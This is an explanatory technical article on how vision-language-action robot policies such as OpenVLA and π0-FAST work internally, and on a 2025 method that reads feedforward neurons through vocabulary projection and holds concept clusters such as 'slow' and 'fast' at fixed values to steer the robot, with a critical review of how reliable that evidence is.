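# Grouping transformer neurons by concept to control robot policies

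## Robot policies built on language models, and the neurons inside them

A robot policy is a program that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a neural network that has already learned to relate images to text. It takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary words, such as "place seal on blue plate", and outputs robot commands. Because the network started out as a language model, some of its neurons, the small computing units inside it, are closely tied to words such as "slow", "safe" or "up". This raises the question of whether an operator can make the robot move more slowly by holding a handful of neurons tied to "slow" at a fixed value while the robot works, without retraining the model or changing the instruction.

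In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) sorted neurons into concept clusters, sets of neurons whose associated words express the same concept. They then fixed the activity of one cluster at a time in two robot policies. They presented the work at the Conference on Robot Learning in September 2025 and describe it as the first framework for interpreting and steering vision-language-action models through their internal representations.

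### From camera image to motion

To make a VLA, developers take a vision-language model that others have trained on a great many images and texts from the internet, and train it further on recordings of robots at work, so that it learns to imitate the commands in the recordings. The internet training makes up for a shortage of robot data. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports that even the largest robot manipulation datasets hold only 100,000 to 1 million examples, while the language and vision models that VLAs are built on were probably trained on trillions of tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes).

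OpenVLA, the model in that paper, has 7 billion parameters and three parts. A vision encoder, made of two pretrained image networks side by side, turns small patches of a 224-by-224-pixel picture into lists of features. A projector converts those features into the kind of vectors a language model uses for words. The language model, Meta's Llama 2, then processes the image patches and the instruction as one sequence and predicts what comes next.

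Because a language model predicts tokens, OpenVLA represents the numbers in a robot command as tokens. Each step's command consists of seven numbers that control the arm's end-effector (the gripper or tool at its tip). For each of the seven, the developers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. If that range were, hypothetically, 4 centimetres wide, each bin would cover about 0.16 millimetres. Each bin has its own action token, a vocabulary entry that stands for part of a robot command instead of a piece of text. Llama's tokenizer reserves only 100 places for new tokens, so the developers overwrote the 256 least used tokens in its vocabulary.

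At run time the model emits seven action tokens one after another, software converts them back into numbers, the arm moves a little, and the camera supplies a new picture. This cycle repeats about six times a second on a consumer graphics card. The policy sees only the current image, with no history, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) states. So a "slow" movement is a series of separate commands that each move the end-effector a short way, rather than a motion the model plans as a whole.

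Binning may reduce fine control, and generating one dimension after another causes delay (*Embodied Operators and Benchmarking*, 2026). Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, found a worse problem in robots that take many commands per second. Successive commands are then nearly identical, so a model can score well in training by copying the previous token, and it learns little else.

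A tokenizer called FAST compresses a one-second "chunk" of commands before turning it into tokens. It first scales each dimension to run roughly from −1 to 1. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, to rewrite the successive values of each joint as a sum of cosine waves. The low-frequency waves describe the overall shape of the movement and the high-frequency waves describe sudden jumps. FAST multiplies the size of each wave by a constant and rounds the result to a whole number, which is usually zero. Finally, byte-pair encoding, a standard text-compression method, merges combinations of these numbers that often occur together into single tokens. For a two-armed robot folding shirts at 50 commands a second, one second of motion takes 700 tokens under binning and 53 under FAST. FAST uses roughly 30 tokens per arm for each second of motion, regardless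 of the number of commands per second.

π0-FAST is the VLA that uses this scheme. It builds on PaliGemma, a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters from Google, and like OpenVLA it overwrites rarely used vocabulary entries with its action tokens. The difference for anyone who wants to steer it is that an OpenVLA token stands for one number in one dimension, while a π0-FAST token can stand for a bundle of wave sizes drawn from several joints. No single token means "move this joint a little".

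Häon and colleagues use π0-FAST in their robot experiments but often shorten its name to "π0", which can be confused with the original π0. In the original π0, a smaller network attached to PaliGemma, the "action expert", generates continuous commands from random noise, without action tokens. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) explains that policies of this kind work directly in the space of actions.

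In both OpenVLA and π0-FAST, words and motor commands share one vocabulary, and the same final step of the network scores both. Robot training rewards only correct action tokens, so it does not directly train the model to keep "slow" as a concept or to connect it with short movements. Experiments are needed to determine whether concepts from the first stage of training survive robot training and still affect the robot's motion.

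Researchers need open weights to examine these models, because they cannot hold a neuron at a chosen value in a network they can reach only through a company's servers. A recent review, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), calls OpenVLA the first fully open-source VLA of its size and notes that an improved fine-tuning recipe, OpenVLA-OFT, has since raised its speed and success rate. Results for plain OpenVLA therefore describe an older version of the model.

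Häon and colleagues ran OpenVLA in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household-style manipulation tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO* (2023) defines suites of ten tasks each that vary the spatial layout, the objects or the goal, and another suite of 100 mixed tasks. The ten longest-running of those 100 tasks form LIBERO-Long, the suite used for OpenVLA. Häon and colleagues ran π0-FAST on a UR5, a real six-joint arm fitted with a gripper and two cameras. On the UR5, the model outputs chunks of ten joint and gripper positions. The positions in its training data were recorded at ten per second, so in a slow movement, neighbouring positions in a chunk are close together.

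### The feedforward layer as a weighted sum

The language model keeps a vector for each token position, which may hold an image patch, a word of the instruction or an action token already emitted. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its output back to it. Researchers call the vector the residual stream. Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, credits the idea in its course notes to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, a matrix multiplication turns the vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the scores determine the next token.

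Two kinds of layer alternate along the stream. Attention layers carry information from one position to another. Feedforward layers work on each position by itself, and they hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. The neurons of the opening question sit in the feedforward layers. If $x$ is the residual stream at some position, the layer's output is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i(x)\, v_i ,$$

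and the stream becomes $x + \mathrm{FFN}(x)$. (The formula leaves out constant bias terms.) Here $m$ is the number of feedforward neurons in the layer. The activation $a_i(x)$ is a single number, which depends on the input. The value vector $v_i$ is a fixed direction, as long as $x$ itself, and it is the same for every picture and every instruction. A neuron can only add more or less of its own direction. To hold it at a fixed value is to replace $a_i(x)$ by a constant and leave $v_i$ alone.

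These directions number in the hundreds of thousands. OpenVLA's language model has 32 layers of 11,008 feedforward neurons, or 352,256 in all, and PaliGemma's has 18 layers of 16,384, or 294,912 (both totals are calculated from the layer sizes). Häon and colleagues give 352,255 for OpenVLA, but they divide the set into early and late halves of 176,128 neurons each, which add up to 352,256. A cluster of ten neurons is about 1/35,000 of OpenVLA's total.

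Earlier research on text models also wrote the layer this way. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that a feedforward layer works like a lookup table. Each neuron has a "key", a set of input weights that detects some pattern, and a "value", which is what the neuron contributes when the pattern appears. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 text passages that most strongly activated each one, and asked graduate students to look for what the passages had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. Patterns in the lower layers mostly involved wording, such as passages that end in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers were more often topics, such as television shows.

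The neurons averaged 3.6 patterns each, rather than one, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. The layer adds up their contributions, so the others can outweigh any single neuron. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron in it.

Häon and colleagues follow the method of the second paper, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022). This method, called vocabulary projection, interprets each value vector by the vocabulary entries whose scores it raises. The paper also reports a precedent for the robot experiment, in which increasing the weight of only ten value vectors in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, cut the toxicity of its text by almost half.

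One detail has changed since those papers. Older feedforward layers often pass each neuron's input through a function that returns zero for anything negative, so activations there are never below zero. Llama 2 and PaliGemma use gated layers, in which the activation is a product of two numbers,

$$a_i(x) = g(k_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x),$$

where $k_i$ and $u_i$ are two sets of input weights and $g$ is a smooth function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes negative ones towards zero. The second factor can be negative, and then the neuron pushes the stream away from $v_i$. Häon and colleagues give the same $g$ for both models, a function called GELU; Llama models in fact use a close relative, Swish. This makes no difference to the sum above, and Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*,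 apply the key-value reading to gated layers without trouble. It does mean that "on" and "off" are loose words for such a neuron, which can also run in reverse.

### Concepts as directions, and neurons with several meanings

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why adding a fixed vector to a network's activations would slow a robot down. It holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. If "slow" is a direction in the residual stream, then moving the stream along it should make the rest of the network compute as if slow movement were needed.

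In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form already has counterexamples, since GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form has plenty of support but is very hard to refute, and showing that a concept is a direction in one model does not show the same for other concepts or models. Steering needs only the weak form, but the concept being steered must be a direction in the particular model and layer used.

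An example from the survey shows why the choice of concept matters. Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello, then used a linear test to read the colour of each stone from the model's activations, with 62 to 75% accuracy. When they tested instead whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The model had encoded the stones by player rather than by colour, which is the description a person would try first. Similarly, people describe robot motion as "slow", but the network may or may not organise its commands by that concept.

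Steering single neurons also requires the direction for "slow" to roughly coincide with the value vectors of particular neurons. The linear representation hypothesis does not imply this. Häon and colleagues call it serendipitous that meaningful directions align with individual neurons in many large models, but often they do not align. A polysemantic neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts; *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

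The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, is superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so it represents them as directions that are not quite at right angles, which causes some interference. This works because few concepts are active on any one input. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that rare concepts are the natural candidates for this treatment, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of concepts that a model can store and still read off linearly can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which developed the idea in very small networks, found both polysemantic and cleanly interpretable neurons in the same layer, and noted that neurons in the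 first feedforward layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic.

Steering with a polysemantic neuron also moves the stream towards the neuron's other concepts. Suppose a neuron's value vector is 0.8 parts "slow" and 0.6 parts "left", with the two directions at right angles. Holding the neuron at 10 moves the stream 8 units towards "slow" and 6 units towards "left", and changing the value scales both together. A group of neurons may reduce this side effect, but not if their other parts all point the same way. Ten such neurons, each held at 1, still add up to 8 units of "slow". If their other parts point in ten unrelated directions, those parts add up to only about 1.9 units (0.6 times the square root of ten).

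The better-known remedy is to look for cleaner directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that many directions found by such methods are substantially less mixed than individual neurons. Häon and colleagues concede that single neurons are worse at separating concepts that are spread over several neurons. They chose neurons because the value vectors are already in the model's weights and need no examples, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs a large training set, and what it finds depends on that set. Open robot datasets are small and unlikely to cover everything that a VLA may have retained from its earlier training on text and images. For example, a collection of pick-and-place recordings may contain little that would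 make a feature for "careful" or "risk" appear.

Researchers disagree about how much is lost by using plain neurons instead of sparse autoencoders, even in text models. Ye and colleagues found that plain feedforward neurons and sparse autoencoders scored similarly on the same interpretability benchmarks, with the autoencoders slightly ahead in some respects, but all five models they tested produce text rather than control robots.

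## Reading a neuron's meaning from the words it promotes

A value vector in OpenVLA is a list of 4,096 numbers with no label such as "slow" or "up". Vocabulary projection finds words for it by applying the model's last step, a matrix that scores every vocabulary entry, and listing the highest-scoring entries. Häon and colleagues use these word lists to choose which neurons to steer, so the lists' reliability matters.

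### From a value vector to a list of words

The output matrix holds one vector $w_j$ for each vocabulary entry $j$. The model scores an entry by taking the dot product of $w_j$ with the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, the score is too, and feedforward neuron $i$ directly contributes $a_i(x)\,(w_j \cdot v_i)$ to it, apart from any effects through later layers. A researcher can compute $w_j \cdot v_i$ from the weights alone.

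Vocabulary projection does this for every token and then applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$s_{ij} = w_j \cdot v_i, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

The researcher sorts the tokens by their shares and reads the top of the list.

In this invented example, a model has a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of five entries, one of which is an action token for a short step of the arm. The neuron's value vector is (2, 1).

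| Vocabulary entry | Output vector | Score | Share after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| "slow" | (1.5, 0) | 3.0 | 50% |
| "calm" | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 30% |
| short-step action token | (0.5, 1) | 2.0 | 18% |
| "plate" | (0, −0.5) | −0.5 | 1.5% |
| "fast" | (−1.5, 0.5) | −2.5 | 0.2% |

A reader of this table would call the neuron a "slow" neuron. The order of the words matters more than the percentages, which depend on the vector's length. Doubling the value vector to (4, 2) raises the share of "slow" from 50% to 66% but doesn't change the ranking.

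The sign of the activation matters more. The gated neurons in Llama 2 and PaliGemma can have negative activations. At an activation of −1, every score in the table changes sign, and "fast" comes first with 86%. A list of top tokens shows only what a neuron promotes when its activation is positive. For a gated neuron, the bottom of the list can be just as informative.

The models also rescale the residual stream just before the output matrix, with a separate learned factor for each coordinate. Häon and colleagues describe only the multiplication by the matrix. Leaving out the rescaling could move some tokens up or down the list, though it seems unlikely to change the list's overall theme, such as slowness.

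### Word lists before and after robot training

Robot training could in principle have erased the word-like directions that PaliGemma learned from text and images. To check, Häon and colleagues drew 10 value vectors at random from each of PaliGemma's 18 layers, and did the same for π0-FAST. They preferred this pair to Llama 2 and OpenVLA because PaliGemma's vocabulary is larger, which makes single tokens easier to interpret. For each vector, they checked whether at least four of the top 30 tokens shared a pattern, a test from Geva and colleagues' 2022 paper. They called a pattern non-semantic if a shallow rule about spelling or syntax explained it, such as the words all beginning with the same three letters, and semantic otherwise. If a vector had several patterns, they labeled it by the one containing the highest-ranked token.

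Their examples give a better idea of the material than the definitions do.

| Model and layer | Their label | Some of the top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma, 3 | no pattern | strick, campa, laun, increa, accla, reluct |
| PaliGemma, 6 | non-semantic: variable names | EndGlobalSection, SourceChecksum, NSCoder, ScopeManager |
| PaliGemma, 6 | semantic: picture websites | pixabay, gettyimages, shutterstock, unsplash, uefa, Ferdin |
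| PaliGemma, 14 | semantic: mice and keyboards | mouse, keyboard, keys, clavier |
| π0-FAST, 1 | non-semantic: action tokens | ten action tokens, among them numbers 701, 689 and 706 |
| π0-FAST, 14 | no pattern | maneu, shenan, affor, encomp, fortn, philanth |
| π0-FAST, 15 | semantic: strong | tough, strength, toughest, stronger-type variants such as strongest |
| π0-FAST, 18 | semantic: given names | javier, jorge, alberto, felipe, ricardo |

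Häon and colleagues found patterns at similar rates in the two models, and many of the patterns were semantic in both. They conclude that robot training does not destroy the organisation of concepts in the feedforward layers.

The words that the layer-15 neuron promotes most include "tough", "toughness", "strength" and "strongest". These are too closely related to appear together by accident, and the network's latest training never rewarded it for producing any of them. A few lists like this are enough evidence that some concepts survive that training.

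The rates are weaker evidence, partly because the sample has only 180 vectors per model, about 0.06% of the total. If half of the vectors in each model had a pattern, chance alone could easily produce a difference of ten percentage points between the two samples, so finding "similar" rates rules out a collapse but not a moderate loss. The uncertainty is far larger for a single layer, where the sample has only ten vectors. Comparing rates also does not show what happened to individual neurons during training. A model could lose "gentle" from one neuron and gain "basket" in another without any change in the rate.

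The threshold is also generous, because only four of the 30 tokens have to be related and the other 26 may have nothing to do with the label. In the list of picture websites, for example, "uefa" and "Ferdin" come soon after "unsplash". People looking for a pattern in 30 word fragments will sometimes find one by chance. The paper does not include a comparison with randomly drawn directions, which would show how often this happens. It also does not report whether the people judging the lists knew which model each list came from.

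The lists without a pattern raise another doubt about the judging. Every token quoted above from layer 14 of π0-FAST is the beginning of a longer English word (maneuver, shenanigans, encompass, fortnight, philanthropy), which could count as a non-semantic pattern under the paper's definition. "Increa" and "accla" also appear in both patternless lists, although the lists come from different models and from layers 3 and 14. Certain rare fragments may score highly for many unrelated vectors, in which case their presence would reflect the output matrix much more than the neuron.

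### Action tokens among the words

Action tokens count as a non-semantic pattern in this scheme, so the total share of patterned neurons could have stayed the same even if action tokens had replaced words. Häon and colleagues therefore measured the proportion of action tokens among the top 100 tokens for the value vectors in each layer of OpenVLA and π0-FAST. The proportion was highest in the last layer and at least a few percent in every layer.

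A few percent is more than chance would produce, since OpenVLA has 256 action tokens in a vocabulary of roughly 32,000, or about 0.8%. Häon and colleagues infer that the models have no sharp boundary between early layers that work on the task and late layers that work on control. They think the models refine their choice of action continuously, beginning with the earliest computations.

The count alone does not establish that inference, because robot training can change both the value vectors and the action tokens' output vectors. If training made those output vectors similar to each other, any value vector that pointed towards one action token would point towards many, and action tokens would appear together throughout the network even if no neuron had changed. The layer-1 neuron whose top ten tokens are all action tokens is consistent with either explanation. Projecting PaliGemma's original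 value vectors through the trained policy's output matrix would distinguish between them.

The paper's introduction makes a stronger claim, that robot training rewired "less than 25%" of the feedforward neurons for action prediction and that a large fraction of the rest represent clear concepts. The paper doesn't define "rewired" or explain how the figure was calculated, so the 25% is best left out of quantitative arguments. The nearest measurement is the count of action tokens by layer, but the proportion of action tokens doesn't determine the proportion of rewired neurons. If 25% of the tokens that neurons promote were action tokens, a quarter of the neurons could be promoting only action tokens, or action tokens could make up a quarter of what every neuron promotes. Measuring how many neurons were rewired would require comparing each neuron in PaliGemma with the same neuron in the policy.

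Häon and colleagues did compare two sets of lists from before and after training for a later and smaller step, in which developers adapt a finished policy to a particular robot. They took the general π0-FAST model and a version fine-tuned on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings made in many real settings. For each token they counted how often it appeared in the value vectors' top-100 lists in each model, and compared the two frequencies with a two-proportion z-test:

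$$z = \frac{\hat p_2 - \hat p_1}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}.$$

Here $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ are the frequencies before and after fine-tuning, $\hat p$ is the pooled frequency across both models, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of cases. Values above about 2 or below about −2 are conventionally considered significant. The tokens with the most extreme values were almost exclusively action tokens. Before fine-tuning, the action tokens were fairly evenly represented among the value vectors' top tokens. Afterwards, some appeared more often than others, presumably depending on whether they were needed for the DROID recordings.

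Words changed much less in frequency. Häon and colleagues took the 200 most frequent tokens in the DROID instructions and found that they appeared on average 1.2 times as often in the fine-tuned model's lists, with an average z of 1.0. A token that appeared in 55 of nearly 295,000 lists before fine-tuning and 66 afterwards would have the same ratio and z, and a change of that size in a single token could easily be due to chance. The fact that most of the 200 became more common is better evidence than the size of any one change. Some tokens became rarer, and Häon and colleagues suggest that these may have been even more common in the original π0 instructions, which they could not obtain.

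The test treats the two models as independent samples, but they contain the same neurons at two different times, so the z values are more useful for ranking tokens than for calculating exact probabilities. The choice of tokens also limits the result. The most frequent tokens in instructions to a household robot are likely to be words such as "the", "put" and "cup". Their slight rise suggests that words in the instructions help preserve word-like directions in the policy, which is how Häon and colleagues interpret it. The rise is weak evidence about "slow", which instructions seldom contain.

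### What the output matrix gets wrong in the middle of the network

Projection applies the output matrix directly to a neuron's output vector, which the model itself never does. After a neuron in layer 5 of PaliGemma writes to the residual stream, 13 more layers read and modify the result before the model applies the output matrix. The top tokens are therefore a good guide to the neuron's meaning only if layer 5 represents "slow" in the same coordinates as the last layer.

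Researchers tested this assumption on the logit lens, a closely related method that a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens applies the output matrix to the whole residual stream at a middle layer, as though the remaining layers added nothing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that it can be unreliable. In two text models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token in more than half of the layers was often the word the model had been given at that position rather than a plausible next word.

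They also measured the lens's systematic bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B by comparing its average prediction over many positions with the model's average output. The two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. A 4-bit gap means the lens typically underestimates the probability of the tokens the model produces by a factor of 16. By the same measure, the final outputs of two models from one family, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits.

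Part of the cause is that the coordinates of two layers differ more the further apart the layers are. Belrose and colleagues call this representational drift, and *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "basis drift". Drift can make a neuron's label wrong. In the toy example, suppose that the layers after the "slow" neuron merely swap the stream's two coordinates. The value vector (2, 1) then reaches the output matrix as (1, 2), and the scores become 2.5 for the short-step action token, 2.0 for "calm" and 1.5 for "slow". The neuron therefore promotes the action token most, although the plain projection ranked "slow" first.

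The tuned lens corrects for drift by learning a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer, which transform the stream at layer $\ell$ to predict the model's final output as closely as possible. Belrose and colleagues found that this removed most of the bias and predicted the output better in every model they tried. The constant cancels out when the stream without a neuron's contribution is subtracted from the stream with it, so the corrected reading for a single neuron is the projection of $A_\ell v_i$ instead of $v_i$.

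A more recent variant, the Jacobian lens, replaces the learned translation with the average Jacobian from a layer to the top of the network, estimated once on web text (*MicroLens*, 2026). A Jacobian is a table of how much each number at the top changes when each number at the layer changes slightly. Multiplying it by a value vector gives the average effect of a small push along that vector, including the effect that passes through later layers, which is much closer to what someone steering a robot needs to know.

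Both corrections need data, which plain projection does not. Training a tuned lens takes about 65 million tokens, spread over 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. An average over web text might also be a poor guide when the input is a picture of a table and a gripper. It may be possible to reuse a lens from another model. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on the text model LLaMA 13B to Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it, and lost little accuracy. But turning a language model into a robot policy is a more drastic change than teaching it to chat. Häon and colleagues used the plain output matrix throughout.

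Image patches, which make up much of the sequence a VLA processes, pose a further problem. *LatentLens* (2026) tested several ways of describing in words the internal vectors at image positions in six vision-language models. The logit lens and a similar baseline typically made only 11 to 35% of these vectors interpretable, while the paper's own method reached 86% on one model. Reading the vectors through the output matrix therefore often misses content that another method can find. The paper tested the residual stream rather than the weights, but when Häon and colleagues hold a neuron at a fixed value, it adds its value vector to that same stream.

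Drift can easily turn a meaningful direction into a jumble of fragments, but it is much less likely to turn a meaningless one into "tough, strength, toughest". A clear list is therefore good evidence that the direction is related to those words, though poor evidence of how they will affect the robot's motion. A neuron whose list shows no pattern may still have a definite function that projection misses, especially in the early layers. The claim that the models work on control from their first layers has weaker support, because it depends on word lists from the layers where the method is least reliable.

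### Promoting a word and responding to it

Even a perfect projection would describe only a neuron's value vector and not its key, the input weights that determine when it activates. The layer-15 "strong" neuron might be active when the camera shows a heavy pot, when the gripper closes, when the instruction contains the word "firmly", or almost never. To find out, a researcher would have to run many robot scenes through the model and record the activations. The same recordings would show how often the neuron's activation is negative, which makes it suppress the words that gave it its label.

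This gap matters less for steering, because fixing a neuron's activation overrides its key, so it makes no difference what would normally activate the neuron. But the gap matters a good deal for the claim that a policy ordinarily uses its concept of "slow" when it moves slowly. *PatchLens* (2026) makes a similar point about the logit lens, which shows what information is present at a layer but not what the model uses. Later layers may overwrite the top-ranked token, and the model may rely on information that never ranks first.

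A robot policy can represent information that makes no difference to its behaviour. *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a study of several robot policies, reports that the policies' internal representations distinguished one instruction from another with 99.3% accuracy, yet in those tests the robots did about as well with no instruction at all. Only an intervention can show whether a direction that projects to "slow" affects the robot's behaviour.

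The action tokens in a list are also easy to misread. OpenVLA uses the same 256 tokens for all seven numbers of a command, so a token's effect depends on which number the model is choosing. One neuron that Häon and colleagues found in OpenVLA has "up" as its top token, followed by the action token for the value 0.428. Promoting 0.428 raises the arm only if the model is choosing the vertical coordinate at that moment. Two tokens earlier or later, it would affect a sideways movement or a rotation instead. In π0-FAST, one token can cover several joints, so a list of action tokens does not translate into a movement.

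### Policies without an action vocabulary

Everything so far assumes that the output matrix produces the commands, but in many newer policies it does not. *A1* (2026) describes a policy with two alternative designs. In one, a small network called a regression head turns the last layer's vectors directly into numbers for the robot. The other uses an action expert, as the original π0 does. The expert is a second transformer of about 400 million parameters, trained with a method called flow matching to predict in which direction, and how fast, to change the initial noise at each step. *VLAFlow* (2026), which uses the same kind of expert, notes that its policies generate no text when they control a robot.

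The widely used open models have made the same change. According to the project page of *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA, outputs all seven numbers in one pass through a regression head, and π0.5, a successor of π0, uses an action expert to refine its commands over 50 steps.

With a regression head, the language model still has its old output matrix, and a researcher can multiply value vectors by it to get coherent lists of words. These lists may still reflect what the neuron meant during the original training, but they don't show which movements it favours, because words and commands no longer share a final scoring step. A researcher would have to get that information from the head, for example by adding a little of the value vector to the residual stream and measuring how much each output changes.

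An action expert's own neurons can't be interpreted from the words they promote, because they write into a separate stream that no matrix connects to a vocabulary. In π0.5, the vectors in that stream have 1,024 numbers. The expert gets information about the picture and the instruction from intermediate results stored by the language model's attention layers, as *VLAFlow* and *A1* both describe. In this design, the language model's last feedforward layer comes after the last point where the expert reads from the model, so that layer's neurons cannot affect the robot's motion. In OpenVLA and π0-FAST, the last feedforward layer is the one with the most action tokens.

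*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models*, published in 2026, treats this as one case of a general problem. The standard tools were developed around properties that text transformers happen to have, and the guide lists seven of these "conveniences" as cautions, labelled A1 to A7. They include a single residual stream, a single output matrix, layers that are all of the same kind, one pass through the network per output, and a target token to check the result against. The guide sorts VLAs into seven types of architecture and identifies which cautions apply to each. Depending on the design, a VLA lacks between two and six of the conveniences, and the tools still produce plausible numbers that no longer mean what they did for a language model.

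The minimum is two, so even the policies most like language models are affected. OpenVLA has one stream and one output matrix, but it needs seven passes for a single command. A recorded demonstration also shows only one of many acceptable ways to pick up a cup, so there is no single correct token to check against. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues also cite the mixture of transformer and diffusion components as part of the reason findings about language models do not simply carry over.

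*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study that illustrates the guide's warning about plausible numbers. In five VLAs, averaging activations over all positions in the sequence destroyed the information needed for action. The usual measure of quality, how accurately the activations can be reconstructed, remained high, so anyone who checked only that measure would have thought the analysis sound.

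The action vocabulary that makes neurons readable in OpenVLA may also make the model less tolerant of interference. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that interventions through sparse autoencoders had a success rate of 0% where the policy used 256-bin action tokens and 99.2% where its outputs were continuous. A likely reason is that a small error in the stream can change which token ranks first, but only slightly shifts a continuous output.

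## Ways of grouping neurons by concept

Vocabulary projection produces a word list for each neuron, which gives about 295,000 lists for π0-FAST and 352,000 for OpenVLA. Steering a robot towards "slow" requires a rule for choosing a few of these neurons. Some published rules match exact words in the lists, others compare the average meaning of the words, and several leave part of the choice to a person.

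### Counting keywords

Häon and colleagues counted keywords to make the four clusters they used on the real UR5 arm:

1. Project every value vector in π0-FAST and keep its ten highest-scoring tokens.
2. Choose one or two keywords for the concept.
3. Count the keywords among each neuron's ten tokens.
4. Take the six neurons with the highest counts.

The "low" and "high" clusters each had only their own name as a keyword. The keywords were "slow" and "safe" for the "slow" cluster, and "fast" and "risk" for the "fast" cluster. The paper also calls the clusters hand-selected. It doesn't explain how the team broke ties or whether a form such as "slowest" counted as a match.

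The paper identifies each neuron by a single number, such as 242,252. If the numbers start at zero and run through the first layer, then the second, and so on, the layer of neuron $i$ is

$$\text{layer}(i) = \left\lfloor \frac{i}{m} \right\rfloor + 1,$$

where $m$ is the number of neurons per layer, 16,384 in π0-FAST and 11,008 in OpenVLA. For neuron 242,252 the division gives 14.79, so the neuron is in layer 15. The paper treats the first half of OpenVLA's numbers as the early layers, which supports this assumption for OpenVLA. For π0-FAST it is only the most natural reading.

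The table shows the "slow" and "fast" clusters, with layers calculated in this way. The vocabulary has separate entries for "slow", "Slow" and "SLOW", and for the same word with a space in front, so the published lists contain many repeats. The table gives each word once, but the number of matches includes every printed token that contains a keyword.

| Cluster | Neuron | Layer | Matches | Some of the words in its list |
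|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 73159 | 5 | 5 | slow, slowest, calm, calmer, soeur, hairc |
| slow | 104785 | 7 | 4 | slow, tempo, maksi, lacable |
| slow | 230490 | 15 | 9 | safe, safety |
| slow | 234025 | 15 | 5 | slow, slowly, four action tokens |
| slow | 242252 | 15 | 8 | safe, safely, safer, safety |
| slow | 243496 | 15 | 5 | safe, ArgumentParser, memoized, Ainda |
| fast | 239787 | 15 | 7 | risk, risks, riesgo (Spanish for "risk") |
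| fast | 240184 | 15 | 5 | fast, quickly, tolerably |
| fast | 259344 | 16 | 8 | risk, risky, riesgo |
| fast | 262123 | 16 | 7 | fast, faster, fastest, quick, quicker |
| fast | 271027 | 17 | 9 | fast, faster, fastest |
| fast | 273133 | 17 | 6 | fast, faster, veloce (Italian for "fast"), two action tokens |

The "slow" cluster has three "slow" neurons and three "safe" neurons, and the "fast" cluster has four "fast" neurons and two "risk" neurons. In the "slow" cluster, the "safe" neurons have the cleaner lists, with 22 matches against 14 for the "slow" neurons. If this cluster slows the robot, it is unclear from that result alone whether the "slow" or the "safe" neurons are responsible.

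The "slow" cluster includes neuron 104785, which had only four matching tokens. If Häon and colleagues applied their rule strictly, at most five of the model's 294,912 neurons had more than four. Token lists dominated by "slow" or "safe" would then be very rare in π0-FAST, and a larger cluster would soon have to include neurons with only a few matches.

Counting matches also favours neurons tied to one word over neurons tied to a concept. A neuron whose top tokens are five spellings of "slow" gets five matches, while a neuron that promotes "slow", "gentle", "calm", "careful", "steady" and "gradual" gets only one, even though its tokens describe slow movement better.

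The "low" cluster is the most mixed of the four. Two of its neurons also promote "high", and one of those promotes "medium" as well. A third promotes names from program code, such as "PerformLayout", and a fourth promotes the first names "Darío" and "Valentín". The "high" cluster is more uniform. One of its neurons also promotes the word in Turkish, Dutch and Chinese, and another also promotes "low". A third promotes the fragment "shenan", which also appeared in a π0-FAST list that had no pattern. This makes it more likely that some rare fragments score highly for many unrelated neurons.

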